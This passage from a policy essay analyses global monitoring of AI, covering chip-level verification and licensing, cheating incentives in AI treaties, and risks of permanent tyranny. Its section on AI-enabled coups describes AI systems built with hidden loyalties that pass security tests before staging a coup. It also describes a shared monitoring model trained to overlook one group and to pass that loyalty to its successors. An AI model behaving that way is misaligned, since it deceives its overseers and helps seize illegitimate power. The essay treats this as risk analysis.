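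States facing a body that only reports can respond by moving their missiles, changing their codes, expelling inspectors or threatening retaliation. They would have few of these options against a policing body that had already disarmed them. If that body also kept the nuclear weapons that Bostrom would allow it as a buffer, those weapons alone would almost give it a decisive advantage.

AI chips make the difference between observing and compelling unusually clear, because engineers could build the same component to do either.

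### Chips that prove, chips that refuse and chips that expire

A flexHEG contains a small secure chip called a guarantee processor. In the design Ansari describes, this processor monitors all instructions and data going into and out of the AI chip. In *Part III* of a report series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what states could do with these devices.

In a verification-based agreement, chips only let their owner prove compliance. One country could ask another to show that no training run on its declared chips had exceeded an agreed size. The owner would know what it was being asked to prove and could refuse. The hardware would not stop a forbidden run, so any penalty would have to come from outside the hardware, such as sanctions.

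A country that secretly falsified its proofs would have a head start until somebody noticed. Its rivals could then respond immediately, because the agreement had never restricted their chips. That limits the head start but makes the agreement fragile, because every participant would still own many unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for work the agreement forbids.

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. It would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed the update. No single state could then rewrite the rules or suddenly abandon them, although a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing ones that don't enforce the rules. But the participants together could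 compel everyone who owned one of these chips to follow the rules they set.

Enforcement of this kind might reduce the need for monitoring. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might leave most AI computing largely untracked and uninspected. They also doubt that chips alone could check every rule, because the harm often comes from how someone uses a computation's result.

A secret escape would be much worse under this arrangement. Suppose a state found a software flaw that let it free a million of its chips from the restrictions at once. Its rivals' chips would remain restricted, and if changes required every state's signature, that state could keep them that way by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie warn that the mere possibility of this disadvantage could make these agreements unacceptable to many key states.

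Engineers could also make a chip stop working unless an authority renewed its license. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and a new license tops it up. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100.

A license lets officials shut down a particular user, even one who has broken no rule. Licensing would help if a government claimed to have lost chips that others suspected it of hiding, since the missing chips would stop working wherever they were. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it would give a government substantially more power over individual users.

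Between states, licensing could let each bloc disable much of another's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie list this among the ways to preserve a balance of power, because countries that had fallen behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. If a chip needs a license from each of several powers, any one of them can shut it down alone, but if a license from any one is enough, they must all agree to shut it down.

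A state that secretly freed its own chips from control, while keeping its power over everyone else's, could switch off its rivals' computing whenever it chose. If it had designed the licensing component, it might not need to tamper with anything. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc supply the guarantee processors for another's chips, because deliberate flaws might let the supplier restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

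The chance of catching an escape depends on how many chips it involves. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. For 5,000 devices it would be over 99 percent. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one, which the sample would miss 999 times in 1,000. Sampling also offers little protection against a design flaw present in every chip if the testers don't recognize it.

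### Whether proof alone adds power

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification would add no "directly restrictive capability" and so would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power. The chip's owner would always know what it was proving and could decline an illegal demand. They add that governments intent on surveillance already have easier ways to conduct it.

They are right that a proof restricts nobody, but their conclusion is too strong. The right to refuse is worth little if refusing brings serious penalties. In the agreement they describe, other states would retaliate against a country that did not supply its proofs. Within its own country, a government could require proof before a data center gets electricity. In both cases governments would do the compelling, but the chip would make this new kind of compulsion practical, since a government can hardly punish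 companies for failing to prove something that nobody can prove.

Hardware built to provide proof might later acquire other functions. An update could add a licensing mechanism, for example, unless the design allowed updates only to loosen the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider such a design and count the inability to add licensing later as a possible drawback.

A more basic objection is that information can shift the balance of power. In the worked case of Coe and Vaynman's model, admitting inspectors could raise what A would get by attacking from 4.5 to 5.7, although A acquired no new weapons. FlexHEG proofs are meant to ease this trade-off between transparency and security by revealing less than an inspector would see. For example, a proof that a data center stayed below a training limit reveals little about its owner's army. A list of every data center is more dangerous because an attacker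 could use it to choose targets.

Some promises would take much more than a narrow proof to verify. Aarne and Petrie note that even an agreement that removed the other dangers of AI might leave states afraid that one of them would get too far ahead for the rest to catch up. The leader could promise not to develop anything that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. They say that verifying this promise in the long run would require other countries to monitor the leader's entire research system, because a new way to stop missiles could come from almost any part of it. Inspectors with that much access would learn a great deal about the leader's forces, which could help give the inspecting countries the kind of decisive advantage the agreement was meant to prevent.

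The claim that verification adds no power is therefore strongest when a narrow proof about a civilian data center goes to several rivals at once.

### When states would stay in an agreement

Critics of AI agreements say that each side would gain too much by cheating. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a model of two rival states. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once the other side notices a violation, both race to build the most powerful AI. Staying in the agreement is worth 1. The other quantities are:

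- *U*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe.
- *p*, the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- *q*, the chance that the first side to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Defecting is worth *U*(1 − *p*)*q*, so a state does better by staying in when

*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1, or equivalently *q* < 1/[*U*(1 − *p*)].

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement then holds if *q* is below 0.74, so a state would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning for cheating to be worthwhile.

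One of their general thresholds is wrong. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, cheating is never worthwhile if *U*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which happens when *p* > 1 − 1/*U*. Their appendix instead gives *p* > 1/*U*, which is equivalent only when *U* is 2. For a prize of 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33 and the printed one is 0.67, which is too cautious. For a prize of 4, the correct threshold is 0.75 and the printed one is 0.25, which is dangerously low. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.3, that agreement would count as safe under the printed threshold, yet a cheater with only even odds of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, so cheating would be worthwhile.

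The summary in the main text also reverses an inequality. It describes a prize worth at least 1.5 times the status quo, but the argument holds only if the prize is worth at most 1.5 times. If the prize were worth 3 times the status quo, a cheater with a 75 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would expect about twice the value of complying. The summary's 75 percent limit is slightly too high, because at a prize of 1.5 times the status quo, cheating would still be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01 times the value of complying.

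| Value of winning (*U*) | Cheating never pays if *p* is above | Highest safe *q* if *p* = 0.1 | Highest safe *q* if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.89 | Any |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

If rivals noticed cheating immediately, *q* would be about 0.5. The safe limits in the bottom row are lower than that, so even instant detection would not sustain the agreement. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage would probably put itself in that row.

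Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare verification with enforcement. Fast detection keeps *q* near 0.5 under verification, while a state that secretly escaped enforced rules could build a long lead before its rivals freed their own chips. If *q* is 0.6 under verification and 0.9 under enforcement, then with their other numbers, cheating is worth 0.81 under verification and about 1.2 under enforcement. Verification would then be more stable, as well as giving participants less power over one another, and Aarne and Petrie think this is likely. They make an exception for a world in which breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, because verification would come too late. In April 2025 they did not find such a world particularly plausible.

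The results are sensitive to the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the highest safe *q* in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. It might also be difficult to get the leading country to join. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning would have an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out unless others offered it concessions or it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 percent.

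Each side also has to believe the other will comply. If both race from the start with equal chances, each expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68. A state that waits while its rival defects with a *q* of 0.7 expects only about 0.41. A government that thought its rival was about to cheat would therefore want to cheat first, even if both preferred the agreement.

### China's suspicions about the H20

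A chip can draw suspicion even when its maker says it has no hidden controls. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to sell in China under American export rules. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

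Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished such switches from optional software that the owner controls, like the feature for finding a lost phone.

Each side had its own interest, Nvidia in selling chips and Beijing in getting Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. But a buyer would still have trouble telling a chip that can only report its location from one that can also receive an order to stop. Aarne and Petrie propose that each rival bloc supply its own security processor for every device, and that the device lock itself if the two processors disagree. They suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of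 the cost of a chip, which they think would be tolerable.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, had not become law as of October 2026. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks on exported AI chips within six months of becoming law. Those checks alone would not let officials turn a chip off. But the bill would also have required the Commerce Department to study additional security mechanisms, and a suspicious buyer could reasonably wonder what those would be.

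### A treaty run by two countries

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would combine the power to observe with the power to compel worldwide. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it. Other powerful states might join the Council later, but the draft lets a small number of parties change the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and both countries would also check compliance independently.

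Besides limiting training runs, the treaty would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers the verification system. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban. Countries that did not join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

Scher and colleagues include outsiders because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did.

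The United States and China would each have their own armed forces and their own information about the other, so the treaty would not obviously give either a decisive advantage over its main rival. Brazil or Indonesia would be in a weaker position. Either country would have to let the coalition monitor its large computing facilities and restrict its researchers, under limits that the two much stronger states could revise. Neither could do much if those two states agreed to use the system for something else.

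Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk," but they think the current trajectory carries more of that risk. They argue that unrestrained AI development could enable extreme concentrations of power through mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. They also describe the research restrictions as narrow, and the agreement would let people keep using existing AI systems.

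The comparison with the current trajectory is persuasive for anyone who shares their view that superintelligence may arrive soon and would probably escape human control. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new controls now to avoid a danger that might take a different form. Even if the comparison is right, it only justifies accepting the risk of abuse. Lowering that risk would require limits on the Council's own powers.

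### Government power to block a training run

A similar argument is under way inside the United States. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He calls instead for legislation on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of frontier development.

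The testing proposal includes a power to compel. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or their licensed contractors would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training runs as well as public releases. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination close to a license to train, because the agency could act even when no harm was imminent.

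Amodei's earlier essay, published in September, compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November proposal partly answers this objection, though Anthropic's own measures still depend on its goodwill. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but this is a voluntary experiment that the company could end.

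David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. He meant that leading AI companies would shape regulation to suit themselves, which is different from a faction seizing a monitoring system. In September, he had argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, without an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In October, he criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

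Sacks has a point about fixed limits, because more companies will exceed any given limit as computing gets cheaper. The capability thresholds Amodei prefers would avoid that problem, but they would give officials more discretion, because it is easier to dispute whether a model is dangerous than how many operations went into it. Liability is a weaker answer to catastrophic risks, because lawsuits come after the harm and no company could pay for the deaths of 15 percent of humanity.

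The federal government was already restricting AI models without the defined process that Amodei wants. In June 2026 it issued a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). By October the Trump administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. A published procedure with a right of appeal might therefore restrain officials more than no new law would.

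An American licensing agency would not observe foreign armies or command any forces, so by itself it would be far from having a decisive advantage. The greater danger is that officials might favor one company. If they could stop training runs at every other company, they would decide who built the most capable model, and the favored company or its allies in government might gain a decisive advantage.

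A national agency also could not slow down foreign developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He wants the United States to pause and then try hard to negotiate an international deal, such as the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under such a deal, the controlling council could block training at laboratories in countries that had no vote on it.

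## Whether a captured system could become permanent

Anyone who seized the power to coerce people worldwide would still have to keep it. Despotic regimes have usually ended because foreign rivals defeated them, successors abandoned their policies, subjects revolted, or officials refused orders. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar list for totalitarian states: war, resistance and failed succession plans. A captured monitoring system could become permanent only if it made all of these threats very unlikely.

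### Foreign rivals and successors

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed this problem in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Allies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" in its thirteenth year. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China was much freer under Deng Xiaoping than under Mao. Caplan asks whether these short lifespans were inherent in totalitarianism or just good luck.

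Caplan thinks having rivals makes succession riskier for a totalitarian state. To keep up with them, the state must let its rising officials learn about the outside world. Some of these officials notice that people elsewhere are richer and happier, lose faith in the system, and loosen it when they inherit power. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could raise its next leaders in ignorance. He concludes that the great dangers are movement toward world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

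Monitoring could help solve it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that better lie detection might let a regime exclude anyone who isn't a true believer. Even without lie detectors, a regime that had recorded every candidate's conversations since childhood would know a lot about what each one believed.

Longer lives would delay succession, though perhaps not by much under present conditions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The figure is low because dictators usually lose power for other reasons before old age ends their rule. If monitoring prevented coups and revolts, old age would become a much more important limit, and ending aging would add far more than four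 years.

How a monitoring body affects foreign rivals depends on what it controls. A registry of AI chips would leave every army in place, but an institution that had disarmed every state to prevent first strikes would face no foreign army. It could also suppress the kind of comparisons with other countries that demoralized Soviet officials, by making countries alike or by controlling what people learned about them.

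### Revolts and refused orders

Many revolts succeed because the people with guns decide not to use them. During the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases," as Bostrom notes. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Surveillance had made opposition harder in East Germany, but the government still fell in 1989 when its forces would not fire on the crowds.

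Monitoring by itself therefore prevents revolts better than refusals. A system with human staff might even make refusals more likely, because it would need so many people. Checking 8 million false alarms a day would take a million officers. If a tenth of them stopped work in protest, 800,000 alarms a day would go unexamined.

AI could replace those officers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which a regime assigns each person a loyal AI system, as capable as a human, to watch them full time. In 2022, renting hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. That comes to $87,600 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for 8 billion people, which is six times current world output. The price would have to fall about 630-fold to match Bostrom's estimate of $140 a year for the Panopticon. Finnveden and his coauthors cite estimates that the price of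 computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the drop would take 11 to 36 years.

They doubt that a dominant regime would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop other people from building weapons that could threaten it and from settling parts of space beyond its reach. If its AI soldiers and administrators were truly loyal, it could even tolerate open dissent, because the dissenters would have nobody to win over.

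Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways someone might gain control of such a force. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A few people inside an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Or the leaders of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup after an army deploys them.

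Hidden loyalties in AI models are especially dangerous for a monitoring body. Suppose ten rival states share control and employ their own analysts but all rely on the same model to flag suspicious activity. Whoever trained the model could make it overlook one group's preparations. Even a model without a hidden loyalty would miss some plotters, so auditors might easily mistake a deliberate omission for ordinary error. If the model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

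Davidson and his coauthors recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and buying the AI for critical government functions from several independent suppliers. Some of the power to refuse would then pass from officials and soldiers to these suppliers.

### A supplier that refused

A dispute in 2026 tested how effective that power is. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that existing laws and military policies already covered those concerns. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typically applied to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton,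 *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The Pentagon had used two statutes to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

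Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of two kinds of work, but it could not keep the government from finding another supplier. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. A coup can fail if a modest share of the troops refuse to take part, but AI suppliers can stop a government only if every capable one refuses. If three suppliers each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all three did would be one in eight. Even that would not stop a government that could use a model anyone can download.

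There is also a democratic objection to relying on suppliers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but the military cannot depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. He has a point, since a company able to veto a tyrant's orders could also veto those of an elected government. But his argument depends on the law continuing to forbid the dangerous uses, and someone who had captured the government might be able to change the law.

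### How a regime could keep its goals from drifting

Loyal AI enforcers would not keep a regime going forever if their goals gradually changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to prevent this. Their argument has three steps:

1. The regime stores its goals in detail. Founders who write a constitution cannot answer questions about cases they never imagined. They could instead preserve an AI system that had studied their views closely, or perhaps digital copies of their own minds, and let later officials consult it. With error-correcting codes and copies in many places, the record could last for millions of years.
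2. The regime keeps its working AI systems faithful to those goals. It often resets them to a state it has tested, has other systems supervise them, and settles hard questions by starting up several fresh copies of the original and taking a majority vote.
3. The regime prevents anyone else from interfering. This requires it to have uncontested military and economic dominance already.

Voting among copies of a model can make errors extremely rare. If each of eleven copies had an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, most of them would misjudge it about once in two billion cases. But copies of the same model probably share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest presenting the evidence to each copy in a different order and avoiding any question that still divides them. A very cautious regime could halt technological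 and philosophical progress altogether so that few new questions came up.

They consider the first and third steps solid and are less sure of the second. They are especially confident that a society could be stable on Earth for millions of years, since stagnation would be enough. They give at least a 20 percent chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible, and think alien civilizations are the most likely thing to disrupt it.

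These claims are about what a regime could do and leave open whether anyone would want to do it. People may hesitate to build an institution they could never change. The argument also depends on engineers learning to give AI systems goals reliably, which they do not yet know how to do. A ruler who handed enforcement to AI before then might lose control to it.

The third step deserves the most attention from anyone designing a monitoring body. AI can replace a ruler's watchers and soldiers, but it cannot make a foreign army loyal to him. As long as several powers keep their own forces and AI, a regime that captured one of them would still face rivals. Foreign rivals therefore seem the most likely of the four traditional checks on despots to survive worldwide monitoring, but only if the monitoring body has not disarmed them.

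### Comparing the two dangers

Estimates of the chance of permanent tyranny are guesses. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if the number falls to one. 80,000 Hours considers 5 percent much too high because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual, although Caplan asked only about tyrannies that last a thousand years. In a later profile, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it called a highly simplified calculation.

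Even small yearly risks add up. If the yearly chance of an event is *x*, the chance that it happens at least once in 200 years is

*P*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)²⁰⁰.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe without monitoring is 0.2 percent, and that monitoring brings a 0.1 percent yearly chance of irreversible capture. Over 200 years, the chance of a catastrophe without monitoring would be about 33 percent, and the chance of irreversible capture with monitoring would be about 18 percent. A 0.1 percent rate could mean that someone captures the system about once a century and that one capture in ten proves irreversible.

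It might seem that monitoring wins, 33 to 18. But that would be true only if monitoring prevented every catastrophe and the two outcomes were equally bad. Let *d* be the yearly chance of catastrophe, *c* the yearly chance of irreversible capture, *r* the share of the catastrophe risk that monitoring removes, and *B* how many times worse capture is than catastrophe. Treating the two dangers as independent, monitoring is worthwhile when

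*P*(*d*) > *P*((1 − *r*)*d*) + *B* × *P*(*c*).

If monitoring halves the yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over 200 years falls from 33 percent to 18 percent, a gain of about 15 percentage points. Given the 18 percent chance of capture, monitoring is worthwhile only if *B*, the badness of capture relative to a catastrophe, is less than about 0.8. The last two columns of this table give the break-even value of *B* under other assumptions.

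| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Yearly chance of capture | If monitoring removes half the risk | If it removes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.03% | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.2% for 50 years, then zero | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A greater danger doesn't strengthen the case for mediocre monitoring very much, as the second row shows. At 1 percent a year, a catastrophe within 200 years is likely even if monitoring halves the rate. The 0.03 percent in the fourth row is roughly the annual rate implied by Caplan's 25 percent over a thousand years.

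In the last row, a defense ends the danger after 50 years, but the monitoring system stays in place for another 150. If its operators dismantled it when the danger ended, the break-even value in the final column would rise from 0.5 to about 1.7. This is a good reason for time-limited charters, if somebody can enforce the limit.

The break-even values in the table range from 0.1 to 5, but reasonable values of *B* vary far more. If the catastrophe is human extinction, *B* is probably close to 1, though lower for someone who thinks life under a permanent tyranny would still be worth living and higher for someone who thinks it would be worse than nothing. If the catastrophe is the death of 15 percent of humanity, from which the survivors could recover, *B* could easily be 100 or more. With *B* at 100 and the 0.2 percent catastrophe rate, monitoring that removed 90 percent of the risk would be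 worthwhile only if the yearly chance of irreversible capture were below about 1 in 70,000.

Permanence affects both *B* and the capture rate. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who would call a tyranny a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe if it left all of humanity's chances open once it ended. A century-long dark age might be no worse than the catastrophe that monitoring was meant to prevent.

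The case for monitoring is therefore strongest when the threat is extinction, the system would remove most of the danger, and people could take the system back if someone captured it. The case is much weaker when humanity could survive the disaster, especially if the system would outlast the threat.

### Whether building early would prevent something worse

The calculation assumes that there would be no danger of capture without the monitoring system. Bostrom's argument about preemption challenges that assumption. He expects that a society facing attacks on its cities might rush to build universal surveillance, or might lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting one. People might also drift into near-total surveillance without any crisis, because each step was convenient. A system built carefully in calm times would carry a risk of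 turnkey totalitarianism, but it could still lower the overall risk of tyranny by making a hastily built one unnecessary.

Whether building a careful monitoring system in advance would reduce the risk of tyranny depends on how dangerous a hastily built one would be. Suppose governments build the hasty system only after a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year, or 33 percent over 200 years. If the careful system prevents every catastrophe but has an 18 percent chance of irreversible capture, it reduces the risk of tyranny only if the hasty system's chance of capture would be above 55 percent.

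The careful system probably would not prevent every catastrophe, and after a failure the public might demand that officials remove its safeguards. Suppose a system without those safeguards would be as easy to capture as the hasty one. If the careful system removed 90 percent of the yearly risk of catastrophe, preemption would reduce the risk of tyranny only if the hasty system's chance of capture were above 61 percent. If the careful system removed only half the yearly risk, capture of the hasty system would have to be virtually certain. But if the careful system's own chance of capture were 0.02 percent a year instead of 0.1, preemption would reduce the risk of tyranny even if the system removed only half the yearly risk of catastrophe, as long as the hasty system's chance of capture were above 25 percent.

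In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) doubts that a powerful global surveillance state would stay careful. It would have to stay in power to keep preventing catastrophes, so it would treat suppressing dissent and holding back new technologies as part of its mission. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's 15 percent threshold, including the Khmer Rouge's killing of nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population.

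A commenter on the essay fairly objects that Tabarrok presents Bostrom as recommending what Bostrom only analyzes. Tabarrok's point about incentives would still apply to whoever built such a state, though much less to a body that only reports what it finds. His argument does not refute Bostrom's claim about preemption, because a government that rushed into surveillance after a disaster would have the same incentives and fewer safeguards. But the argument does suggest that 0.1 percent a year may be too low for any system that also commands the police.

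Tabarrok would rather speed up technological progress, hoping that every dangerous invention will soon have an antidote. If he is right, the danger may last only decades, as in the last row of the table, and a permanent monitoring system would not be worth its risks. But faster progress would also bring dangerous inventions sooner, and some may have no antidote.

Caplan also objects more generally to acting early. He thinks moderation and inaction are underrated, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that then turns totalitarian, although he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. His historical examples are problems such as poverty, which countries could observe for decades while they tried different policies, so they offer little guidance about a weapon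 that gives only a few days of warning.

A careful early project would also need public consent to be legitimate, and the whole world is unlikely to consent. Everyone would certainly lose some privacy, while each person would gain fairly little safety. If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year, someone who lives to 80 has about a 15 percent chance of seeing one. If a catastrophe would kill 15 percent of humanity, that person has about a 2 percent chance of dying in one. Many people would accept constant surveillance to avoid that risk, but many would not.

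Even if most people agreed, dictatorships would have to take part. A dictator who joined would run the system inside his own country, over people who had no vote on it. Forcing him to join would require the power that makes permanent capture possible. Democracies could start without him, but their system would miss any attack prepared in his territory.

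## Limiting what the monitoring body can learn

A captured monitoring system is less dangerous if it contains little information. Someone who seized a registry that could only show whether a laboratory had exceeded a legal limit would gain much less than someone who seized a record of everything people had said and done. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes tools for building narrow systems like that registry.

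Structured transparency requires its designers to decide in advance who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. An old example is the secret ballot, which lets the public learn who won an election without learning how anyone voted.

### Five controls on a flow of information

Suppose an international body wants to know whether anyone is ordering pieces of a dangerous virus from several DNA-synthesis companies, a few pieces from each. The companies don't want to show their customer lists to the body or to each other. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which in this case would work as follows:

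- **Input privacy.** A computer can process the companies' records without anyone else being able to read them.
- **Output privacy.** The body cannot work backward from the answer to learn about other customers.
- **Input verification.** The body can check that the records really came from the companies.
- **Output verification.** The companies and the body can check that the computer ran the search they agreed on.
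- **Flow governance.** Nobody can change the search, or who receives the answer, without the consent of those entitled to a say.

A system can do well on some of these and still fail. Singapore's TraceTogether protected its inputs well, but its governance was weak because the police could demand the data.

Older methods of sharing information have three problems. The first is copying, since a person who has a copy of some data can use it for anything. The second is bundling. For example, a driver's license proves that its owner is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the owner's name and address. The third is recursive oversight. If a trusted overseer is hired to handle the data, the overseer then knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch the overseer.

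Trask and colleagues think cryptography can help a lot with bundling and recursive oversight. With secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its data secret. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, though even simple tasks then take a lot of computing. Copying is harder to deal with, and they say no tool will ever truly solve it.

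### Better privacy and better security

Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, argued in a 2018 talk that people spend too much time debating how much privacy to give up for security and too little looking for ways to have more of both. His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without a dog, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. The dog also makes the search more accountable, since the bag's owner can hear whether it barked.

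Garfinkel expects software to do the dog's job more and more often. Software can examine data without any human needing to see it, and auditors can check one program more easily than thousands of officers. Using software also makes it less likely that someone will look up a former girlfriend, an abuse common enough at the NSA to have a nickname, "LoveInt." Garfinkel mentions a method for detecting tax fraud that, without collecting companies' financial records, finds mismatches between the purchases and sales they report. He believed the Estonian government had already used it.

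The argument is convincing for a dog that rarely makes mistakes, though even rare mistakes add up when police search billions of people. Automation also replaces human officers, who might refuse a tyrant's orders, with software that will not. Garfinkel's talk does not mention this drawback.

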